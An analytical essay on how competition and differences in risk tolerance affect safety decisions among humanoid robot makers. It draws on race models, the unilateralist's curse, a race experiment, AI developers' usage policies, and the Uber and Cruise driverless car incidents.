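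They give a historical case of secrecy making a race worse. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviets had 4.

### Translating the terms to robot makers

The number of rivals depends on the market. A company selling household humanoids to Americans has few serious competitors, while a Chinese company that rents out dancing robots has many.

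Enmity is probably well below 1 for most makers. Five companies each had at least 5% of humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026, so a maker can still have a business without coming first. Enmity is closer to 1 for a startup whose investors will fund only the leader.

The term μ is harder to judge, but shared technology should lower it. When makers buy the same hands and motors and adapt the same open models, their robots become more alike, and skipping six months of testing can decide who launches first. Shared suppliers weaken a leader's cost advantage, but they could also make cutting corners more tempting.

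Robot makers constantly publish videos of their robots, but many of the demonstrations are staged, so rivals have only a rough idea of each other's progress. Customers also choose robots for many reasons besides performance. These conditions are closer to the less decisive races of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where openness improves safety, than to the original model, where openness reduces it.

### When the accident hurts its maker

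The original model's treatment of disaster fits robots least well. It assumes that a disaster leaves everyone with nothing, whoever caused it, but if a humanoid robot falls on a customer, its maker pays for the damage and its rivals are mostly unaffected.

Suppose an accident costs the winning maker *L* in compensation and lost customers, on top of the lost prize. *L* is measured as a multiple of the prize, so *L* = 1 means this added loss equals the prize. Repeating the derivation for *e* = 1 and no information gives *s* = μ/*n* + *L*/(1 + *L*). With five makers and μ = 2, the risk falls from 60% to 40% if *L* = 0.25, and to 10% if *L* = 1. The risk falls because winning with dangerous robots is now worth less, and each cut in safety adds more to the winner's expected loss.

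So the alarming percentages in the table don't apply to robots. But the number of rivals still matters, since the formula includes μ/*n*. The result also assumes that the maker can pay. If the maker is a startup with little money, *L* is small.

Buyers who are willing to pay for safety can also change the result. Suppose demand for visible precautions offsets half the delay they cause, so that a team's score is *c* − *s*/2. Cutting corners then gains a team half as much, and the risk in the original five-team example falls from 60% to 20%. If demand offset the whole delay, the most careful maker would have the advantage and nobody would cut safety.

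Buyers can only reward safety they can see. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews the economics of product safety and reports that the less consumers can tell about a product's safety, the further manufacturers' care tends to fall below the efficient level. Buyers of humanoid robots can tell very little, since they can't check an emergency stop or look up an accident rate.

Companies also have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A robot collision injures a particular person at a known time, and the machine carries a brand name. But a home robot that leaks video, or one that an attacker takes over through a flaw like the one in Unitree's Bluetooth setup, may do harm that nobody ever traces. Competition could therefore lead makers to neglect security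 even if they take fair care to prevent collisions.

Some of the harm may spill over to rivals. After a shocking accident, customers might avoid every humanoid, or a government might ban them all from homes. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a related problem, in which the loser's carelessness also adds to a danger that both sides share. If both contribute equally to that danger and enmity is 1, each chooses half as much safety as when only the winner's safety matters, at least in the version where nobody knows anyone's capability. Each side's precautions slow it down, but part of the benefit depends on what the other side does. Robot makers would face a mild form of this problem to the extent that the public judges them as a group.

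### Crowded industries

Two papers from 2026 study what happens when more companies enter a race. One of them, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

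When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at that critical number. Below it, they can lower the risk because firms spend some of the money on safety.

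The part about racing toward a loss depends on a catastrophe that reaches bystanders, so it doesn't apply to ordinary robot accidents. A robotics company that expects to lose money on lawsuits can avoid them by closing its humanoid program. The shift toward speed is more relevant, and robotics gives an additional reason to expect it. Makers pay for much of their safety work before the first sale, for example when they build a test site or design a backup circuit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that such fixed spending pays back less when competition reduces each firm's output. A $10 million test program costs $1,000 per robot for a maker that sells 10,000 robots, but $50,000 per robot for one that sells 200. Chinese companies offer over 400 humanoid models, so many makers must be much closer to 200.

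Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two reasons why AI labs go too fast. They compete for a commercial prize, and each lab bears only part of the danger it adds for everyone. In an example with three labs, a critical period of development lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. Competition for the prize explains 65% of the resulting difference in catastrophe risk if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if the chance is 25%. These figures average over the order in which Gan removes the two causes, and they rest on assumed inputs. (Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement of September 2026, and concludes that it wouldn't slow the labs.) Robot makers share little danger with each other, but they also compete for a commercial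 prize, so a good part of the pressure to go too fast could remain.

### Launching now or testing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) has the model closest to a robot maker's decision. In it, two firms share a market, pay for part of the harm they cause, and can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm either launches its product or tests it privately. A firm that launches before its rival keeps more than half of the market in the second period. Choi and colleagues suggest that the model also applies to autonomous vehicles. Most of its assumptions suit humanoid robots too.

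As an invented example, suppose each of two firms has a robot with an independent 10% chance of being unsafe. A monopolist with a safe robot earns 1 per period, and an unsafe launch costs a firm 10. Private testing always finds the problem. A firm that launches alone without testing can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 in the first period, so two firms acting together would both test.

But there is an 81% chance that both robots are safe, and in that case launching early brings a bigger share of the second period's market. If the early firm keeps 75% rather than half, its expected gain is 0.81 × 0.25, or about 0.2. That is more than the loss of 0.1, so both firms launch untested robots.

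If the early firm keeps only 60%, the advantage is worth 0.08, which isn't enough to justify launching alone. But if the rival is about to launch, the two would split the first period's market and its accident costs. Launching then loses only 0.05, so the firm follows. Both firms testing is an equilibrium, and so is both firms rushing. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of rush to the fear of missing out. A rumor about a competitor's launch date could therefore be enough to make a firm abandon a careful test program.

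In the model, firms are more likely to rush when their technology is similar. If both firms rely on the same underlying AI, their robots are more likely to be safe or unsafe together. A firm that expects its own robot to be safe therefore expects its competitor's to be safe too, which makes a head start more valuable.

Competition can also cause too much delay. When private tests are poor and the two products are alike, a firm learns a lot by watching its rival's customers. Each firm may then wait for the other to go first, even when both would earn more if both launched. Household robots could fit this description, since a few months in real homes will probably reveal more than any laboratory test. As the probability of an unsafe product rises, firms in the model go from launching too soon to waiting too long. When the danger is great enough, neither launches early.

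The case for rushing therefore depends on how large an advantage a maker gains by deploying first. In humanoid robots, the advantages in data, customers and unit costs look weaker than makers suppose. But makers decide how fast to move based on how large they or their investors believe those advantages are.

### Two firms pacing toward a safety threshold

The players in the models so far decide only once or twice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability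 and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

Pacing means moving up with the threshold, at speed *g*. The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, an average measure of the disaster risk. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is stable, because the benefit of growing faster together outweighs the danger. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing isn't, since a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two limits, both are stable, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

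With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety progress speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because a firm that stays at the threshold gives up less growth.

For robots, the threshold could represent safety measures such as reliable fall protection and agreed test methods, and capability could represent the degree of autonomy. The disaster would have to be an accident that ends the business for every maker. If safety progresses at the slower rate and time is measured in years, pacing would need a hazard of at least 0.5, which is a 39% chance of such an accident each year. The parameters are only illustrative, but it is hard to imagine plausible ones under which ordinary robot injuries would be enough for pacing. Fear of a shared disaster is therefore unlikely to restrain robot makers by itself. Most of the restraint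 would have to come from their own accident costs or from rules that bind all of them.

Fudenberg and Koh also examine secrecy. If rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay, the firm can meanwhile race unnoticed and build a lead that it keeps after they respond. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that stopping is permanent. In that model, firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop too. When they can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to quit.

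Seeing what rivals are doing can lower safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it helps protect safety in Fudenberg and Koh's. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can respond only by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up, and this threat works only if they can see the rival do it. The repeated game describes robot makers better because they update their machines every few months. They can buy a competitor's robot and test it, but they can't see software that hasn't been released.

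### When competition makes products safer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents the clearest case in which competition helps safety. Several firms buy access to the same AI model from one supplier and use it in competing products. When the model makes a mistake, the firm using it faces fines or a damaged reputation. Safety training reduces these losses on every unit sold, so a safer firm can sell more and take business from its rivals. Firms deciding jointly would ignore the business taken from rivals, because one firm's gain would be another's loss. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit.

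Tsoy's formulas imply that five competing firms would each aim for about twice as much safety training data as the five would agree on together. This assumes that their products are close substitutes (0.9 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and that the accident risk halves whenever the amount of safety training data doubles.

But the same formulas imply that each of the five aims for about 20% less safety than each of two firms would. With more rivals, each firm sells less, so the same safety spending prevents fewer accidents. Competition can therefore make products safer than a cartel would, even though each additional competitor makes them a little less safe. This comparison leaves out the supplier's own safety spending, which can rise with the number of firms it serves and make up some of the difference.

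Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model and considers only lesser errors that become rarer with more training. In robotics, such errors are more like dropped dishes, bruises and pinched fingers than deaths. A maker with thousands of robots would see the small accidents in its repair bills every month and could work out what preventing them is worth, but it might sell robots for years before a fatal fault showed up in its accounts.

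The supplier of the robot's AI model may also spend too little on safety. In Tsoy's model, the supplier bears no accident costs and earns from safety only through the fees it negotiates, so it doesn't receive the full value of its improvements. Many robot makers could end up relying on such a supplier, using a general AI model from a company such as Google or NVIDIA whose name isn't on the robot.

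Nearly all of these models also assume that competitors agree on how dangerous the product is and dislike accidents equally. Robot makers differ on both, so a launch can depend more on the least worried company than on the typical one.

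## How differences in risk tolerance decide who deploys first

Two robot makers can study the same machine and test results, and one will launch while the other waits. The company that launches may expect less harm, care less about harm, or expect other people to bear most of it.

Suppose launching six months early would earn a company an extra $5 million, but a serious accident would cost $400 million in injuries, lawsuits and lost sales. A cautious company thinks launching early carries a 2% chance of such an accident, so it expects to lose $8 million and waits. A more optimistic company puts the chance at 1%, expects to lose $4 million, and launches. A callous company accepts the 2% figure but counts harm at half its real cost, so it launches too. A poor company with only $200 million to lose also launches, even if it accepts the 2% figure and counts harm in full, because bankruptcy would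 leave the victims to bear the remaining losses.

Strictly speaking, the optimistic company is no more tolerant of risk than the cautious one, since it would also wait if it expected an $8 million loss. The three early launches look the same from outside but call for different remedies. Better test data could persuade the optimistic company to wait but would not affect the other two. Compulsory insurance would restrain the poor company, because the premium would reflect the whole $400 million. The callous company would need a fine or a ban.

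Even a rich company with a conscience can undercount the loss from an accident that also hurts its competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players racing to build artificial general intelligence. Each player counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, which is half of what a planner who cares about both players would count. Robot makers share much less of each other's losses, so this undercounting matters less for them.

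### The unilateralist's curse

Differences in estimates can cause trouble even among companies that all want to do the right thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that when any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the 1850s, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do the damage. He imported a dozen or two in 1859, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

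In the model, an action has a true value *V* for everyone, and each of *N* actors estimates *V* with a random error. Each acts if its own estimate is positive. If *V* is negative and each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly getting a positive estimate, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose that deploying a certain kind of robot is harmful, with a true value of −1, and that each firm's estimate of that value has a standard error of 1. A firm deploys only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. The probability that all five firms in a group hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one deploys 58% of the time. With ten firms, at least one deploys 82% of the time.

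None of these firms is reckless, and their estimates are right on average. But the highest estimate determines whether anyone deploys, and it tends to exceed the true value by more as the number of firms grows. The errors don't cancel out over many decisions, because nearly all of them lead to too much deployment. If the true value of deployment were +1, at least one of the five firms would almost certainly go ahead, so excessive caution by the others would do no damage.

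### Shared information and shared mistakes

If the firms shared their evidence and acted on the average estimate, they would rarely make the wrong decision. The average of five independent estimates has a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.45, and is positive only 1.3% of the time.

Robot makers' errors are unlikely to be independent. Many firms adapt the same open models, train in similar simulators and read the same research, so they may all miss the same danger. The table shows what happens if half the variance in each firm's error comes from a source they all share (a correlation of 0.5).

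| Chance of a harmful deployment | Independent errors | Half-shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One firm deciding alone | 16% | 16% |
| At least one of five | 58% | 41% |
| At least one of ten | 82% | 54% |
| Five firms acting on their average estimate | 1.3% | 10% |
| Ten firms acting on their average estimate | 0.1% | 9% |

When firms decide separately, shared errors make a harmful launch less likely, because ten firms with the same blind spot behave more like one firm than like ten independent ones. But shared errors also make pooling estimates less useful, because averaging removes only the errors that firms don't share. Increasing the number of firms that pool their estimates from five to ten then reduces the risk of a harmful launch by only about one percentage point. The firms would gain more from a new kind of evidence, such as supervised trials in real homes, than from more opinions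 based on the same simulator.

Companies also have commercial reasons to hide their failures, and Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree after seeing the same facts. One of their suggestions for such cases is a majority vote among those able to act. With five firms and independent errors, a majority would wrongly favor deployment 3% of the time, nearly as low as with pooling. But a vote among competitors on whether one of them may launch would look a lot like a cartel. A public body that sees every firm's test results could decide instead.

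### Can a firm correct for its own optimism?

A firm can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by requiring a more favorable estimate before it acts. Experienced bidders at auctions do something similar when they offer less than their own estimate of an item's worth, because the winning bidder is usually the one who overestimated it most.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when good and bad actions are equally likely beforehand, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. In the example above, four firms that act on any positive estimate have a 50% chance of launching the harmful robot. A threshold of 1 cuts that chance to 9%, and a good robot with a true value of +1 still reaches the market 94% of the time.

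The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses a well-known model of jury voting to argue that fully rational actors would never just follow their own estimates. Take a scientist deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery that several colleagues also know about. Her decision matters only if none of them publishes, and in that case they probably all think publishing is a bad idea, which should make her doubt her own judgment. But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent, she can't infer what the others think from their silence, so she has reason to trust her own judgment again. The solution is for each person with a favorable impression of publishing to publish only some of the time.

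Suppose that 15 such scientists are each right 75% of the time, and that a mistake in either direction is equally bad. If they all follow their own impressions, a harmful discovery gets out 99% of the time. In the rational equilibrium, each one with a favorable impression publishes with a probability of about 15%, and a harmful discovery still gets out 43% of the time, whereas a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

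The essay cites research on federal auctions in which companies corrected impressively well for the winner's curse. Those companies had bid many times and could see how their purchases turned out. A startup launching its first household humanoid has no such experience, and its investors may have chosen it because its founder is an optimist.

### How well the curse fits robots

The rabbits needed only one release to spread across a continent, but a firm that launches a humanoid puts only its own robots near people. If ten firms each have a 16% chance of launching a harmful robot, the public will probably encounter at least one such robot, but on average fewer than two of the firms will launch one. The amount of harm then depends on how many units those firms sell.

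The curse becomes stronger if one launch sets off others, as can happen in Choi and colleagues' model. It also applies in full when a developer publishes an AI model that anyone can install in a robot, because the developer can't take the model back and the most optimistic user decides what it does.

The actors Bostrom describes all care about the common good. Companies also care about profit, and *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, points out that this creates a separate problem. A launch can be good for the company and bad for everyone else, so a company might go ahead even with a perfectly accurate estimate, and pooling information would not help.

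Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often contain the problem. A chemist with a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on to the next stage even if computer screening suggests side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. In his view, the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Humanoid robots are a new technology, and no stage in their development is as demanding as a drug trial. But most robot accidents are not the rare disasters he has in mind. People will quickly notice a robot that keeps falling over, and its maker can withdraw it. A security flaw in thousands of robots, which attackers might exploit all at once, is closer to the kind of disaster he describes.

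Armstrong also thinks large companies should worry about the curse more than small ones, because a government can more easily regulate away a small company's product than one that millions of people already like. For robots, small companies' limited ability to pay for accidents is a reason for them to worry more than large ones.

A common objection is that progress depends on people who ignore the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may historically have done more good than harm, perhaps because people used to be too deferential and the unilateralist's curse helped correct for this. The objection has some force for home robots, because the first company to put a few into homes produces evidence that every other company can use. But this is a much better argument for small trials that the company can stop than for selling 10,000 robots at once.

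### When more worry means more speed

Fear of accidents can push a company to deploy first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a player that believes its own technology is safer than its rival's. The more harm a catastrophe would do, the more reason that player has to get there first, since winning keeps the rival's more dangerous version from being the one that matters. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism differs from Bostrom's model, in which the least worried actor moves first.

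This reasoning depends on one company winning the whole market. A careful robot maker that launches early doesn't stop a careless one from launching a month later, and several companies already share the humanoid market. "If we don't do it, someone worse will" is therefore a poor excuse for rushing out a household robot. It would be a better one if the first company could set a safety standard that the others had to follow.

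### An experiment with 338 players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment on whether people in a race act on their own attitude to risk or on what their rival does. Each of the 338 participants, recruited online, played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

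Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Choosing Unsafe also paid more within each round. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players knew their maximum and saw their opponent's move after each round.

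Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. A 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference was statistically significant in simple comparisons of the groups, but not once the researchers accounted for how each race had unfolded.

Participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Before the race, each participant had picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

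The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In the two most complete versions of the main analysis, if a player had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by 1.8 to 1.9. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. However, the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057) in the statistical model registered in advance.

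The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han looked at the effect of falling behind only after their registered predictions had failed. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was significant in only one of the two full specifications, the one that also controlled for the player's first move (*p* = 0.048, compared with 0.113 in the other).

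Many of the "unsafe" choices were good play given the payoffs, which helps explain why people took so many risks. Two players who choose Safe throughout a nine-round race get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and, even with the 90% maximum, has only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected payoff of about 99 points. With the 10% maximum, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

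The experiment modestly supports the idea that, for robot companies, a rival's behavior can matter more than a manager's temperament. It doesn't show that risk tolerance is unimportant, because a choice between small coin-flip gambles shows how someone feels about losing a pound or two, which is very different from how an executive weighs an injury to a customer's child. No bystander could get hurt in the game, and each player decided alone within two minutes, without lawyers, engineers or a board. All the players faced a rival, so the results can't show how much more safely they would have played without one.

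Players also saw every Unsafe move immediately. A robot company can see a rival's announced launch date, but usually can't see that the rival skipped a test. If companies copy what they can see, they will copy the date, and a careful company that launches early because it is well prepared could lead a poorly prepared rival to launch carelessly.

### What Google DeepMind allows

Developers' published rules suggest how much risk they will accept and who they expect to bear it. On July 30, 2026, Google DeepMind announced three robot models with different access rules. Outside developers can use Gemini Robotics ER 2, which interprets a scene and plans a task, but only early-access partners can use the two models that turn instructions into movement (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*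 reports more than 100 trusted testers and lists Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots among the partners.

This is a sensible way to limit the unilateralist's curse. As long as Google chooses who gets the movement models, it can refuse or cut off an overconfident company. With the planning model, it relies much more on its terms of use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planning model's official description, tells users to use discretion before deploying the model in commercial or public settings. It also forbids safety-critical work, including healthcare, transportation and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage.

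Read literally, that could rule out almost any full-size humanoid near people, since a fall can foreseeably injure someone. Yet Parada writes about making robots useful "in our homes and workplaces", which is consistent if Google regards the current models as a step toward that goal. But a company in a hurry can read "discretion" as permission to deploy.

Google also leaves much of the safety work to whoever builds the robot. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and restarted it only when the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a similar feature in an earlier model is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and makes customers responsible for safe use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) says the company tested On-Device 2 mainly on stationary two-armed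 robots, so its evaluation did not cover the risks of robots that move around. The paper recommends separate controllers for balance, force and collisions.

The warnings are candid, and a competent robot maker will follow them. They also mean that the company that best knows the model's weaknesses expects someone else to be held responsible for many of the accidents, possibly a startup with very little to lose.

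### OpenAI, weapons and a resignation

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, contain no rule specifically about robots or homes. They forbid using its services to develop or operate weapons, and they require human review before automating high-stakes actions in areas that include medicine, critical infrastructure and "product safety components". It is unclear how the review requirement applies to a robot that adjusts its movements many times a second, since a person can review its plan to carry a pan of hot oil across a kitchen but not each movement. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to particular partners.

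OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows how much a rule's wording can matter. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a red line against using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract only forbids the system from independently directing them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that its other safeguards close the gap. It runs its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and cleared staff involved, and it says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself.

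The cloud restriction is useful but not sufficient, because a remote model can still tell a robot what to do even though the robot needs fast local software to keep its balance. Developers can use Google's planning model this way. The stronger protection is that OpenAI can see how the military uses its models and can end the contract.

Anthropic turned down a deal with the Pentagon over safety concerns before OpenAI accepted one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). OpenAI says it kept the limits Anthropic wanted, but The Decoder describes the wording it accepted as softer. Either way, a customer with several possible suppliers needs only one to agree, so one company's refusal has little effect unless the others refuse too.

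In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI over its agreement with the Department of Defense. Some reports overstated her position. OpenAI told The Decoder that she was responsible for hardware and operations in the robotics division, which Aditya Ramesh leads. Engadget's *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense* (2026) corrected her title from "head of robotics".

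Kalinowski wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She objected mainly to the process and spoke warmly of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. She also said she wanted to keep working on "responsible physical AI". Her resignation is evidence of a disagreement inside one company about how carefully to decide on military uses. It does not show whether OpenAI's robots would be safe around people.

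### What the robot makers promise

Boston Dynamics, Agility and Unitree signed a pledge in 2022 not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots, while Tesla and Amazon did not. The companies' precautions against ordinary accidents are harder to compare because they have made different kinds of promises. In its early warehouse contracts, Agility kept its humanoid, Digit, in areas closed to people. Boston Dynamics tells users of its four-legged robot, Spot, to keep people about two meters away while it is moving. Unitree also tells buyers to keep a safe distance from its humanoids, but it sells them to individuals, who may not have enough room at home to do so.

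In 2022, Amazon introduced Proteus, a wheeled warehouse robot which it said could move among employees without a cage. This doesn't show that Amazon accepts more risk than Agility, because a low, wheeled robot can stop when someone steps in front of it. Elon Musk said in 2021 that people would be able to outrun Tesla's humanoid and most likely overpower it. We can't infer from this promise about the robot's design when Tesla would consider it ready for a home.

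The clearest contrast among makers of home robots is between 1X, which is already selling NEO, and Figure, which has promised to prove safety first. How strict Figure's rule is depends on what it accepts as proof. A maker could make its standard clear by publishing the highest rate of serious injuries per million hours at which it would still sell the robot, along with its estimate of the current rate. Customers and regulators could then tell whether a company was launching early because it expected fewer injuries than its rivals did or because it would accept more.

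## What the record of driverless cars shows

No humanoid maker publishes an injury rate, but driverless car companies have to disclose many of their crashes, and their cars have driven among the public for more than a decade. Three American companies, Uber, Cruise and Waymo, faced similar competition and handled risk very differently. Of the three, only Waymo still develops driverless taxis. Their record doesn't prove that caution wins, because the companies also differed in other ways.

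### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system, with an employee in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

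The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and moving at 44 miles per hour. Even within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking, the car could have stopped in about 135 feet. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

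Uber's system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking hard for false alarms. By then, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had also weakened two backups. One was Volvo's own automatic braking, which Uber had switched off because the two systems' radars might interfere. When a British research center re-created the crash with a standard Volvo, the car either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. Uber later resolved the radar conflict by changing its radar's frequency, and left Volvo's braking on.

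The other backup was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber used to put two people in each car, but it cut this to one in autumn 2017 so that it could run more cars. A new tablet had also made the second person's job easier. Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The agency's chairman called Uber "an organization that unfortunately did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

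The NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't mention deadlines, and the evidence about them comes from the press. Uber had planned to open a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, according to Fortune (2018). Local managers also wanted to give the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a glitch-free ride in April, according to New York Times reporting that Autofile reprinted. The cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per human intervention, which Business Insider compares with more than 5,500 miles for Waymo in California. The comparison is rough because companies count interventions differently and drive on different streets, but Uber was clearly far behind.

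The blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* discusses a report that Uber told its engineers to make the ride smoother for the demonstration, and notes that the simplest way is to brake for fewer things. The one-second delay is consistent with that account, but nobody has shown that the demonstration caused it. Before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller had emailed Uber's leaders to warn of frequent accidents, as Sherman reports in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (2018).

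In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, weak teams take the most risk when they don't know how capable their rivals are. Uber fits that pattern, but bad engineering management could also cause a company to fall behind and have accidents, even without a race.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The taxi, which had no operator inside, braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software failed to detect that she was underneath. The taxi then began to pull over to the side of the road, a maneuver meant to be safe, and dragged her about 20 feet.

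The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the incident for Cruise and GM, and the blogger Dan Luu published detailed notes on its report. The taxi could have driven up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software misclassified the mismatch in wheel speeds as a sensor failure.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise planned to show regulators the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, internet problems interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. When safety staff and engineers asked that afternoon whether to ground the fleet, the chief executive and the chief operating officer said no. Two hours later, Cruise sent the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, a written report that left out the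 dragging. A paralegal filed the follow-up report, which also left it out because nobody had told the paralegal to add anything.

Cruise stressed that Quinn Emanuel had not established any intent to mislead regulators in the meetings. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that Quinn Emanuel's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's, although GM was also a client. Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission is compatible with Quinn Emanuel's finding about the meetings, since the charge concerned Cruise's written report to NHTSA.

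In August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) halved Cruise's San Francisco fleet after one of the cars hit a fire truck, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its reasons, given in *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), included that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

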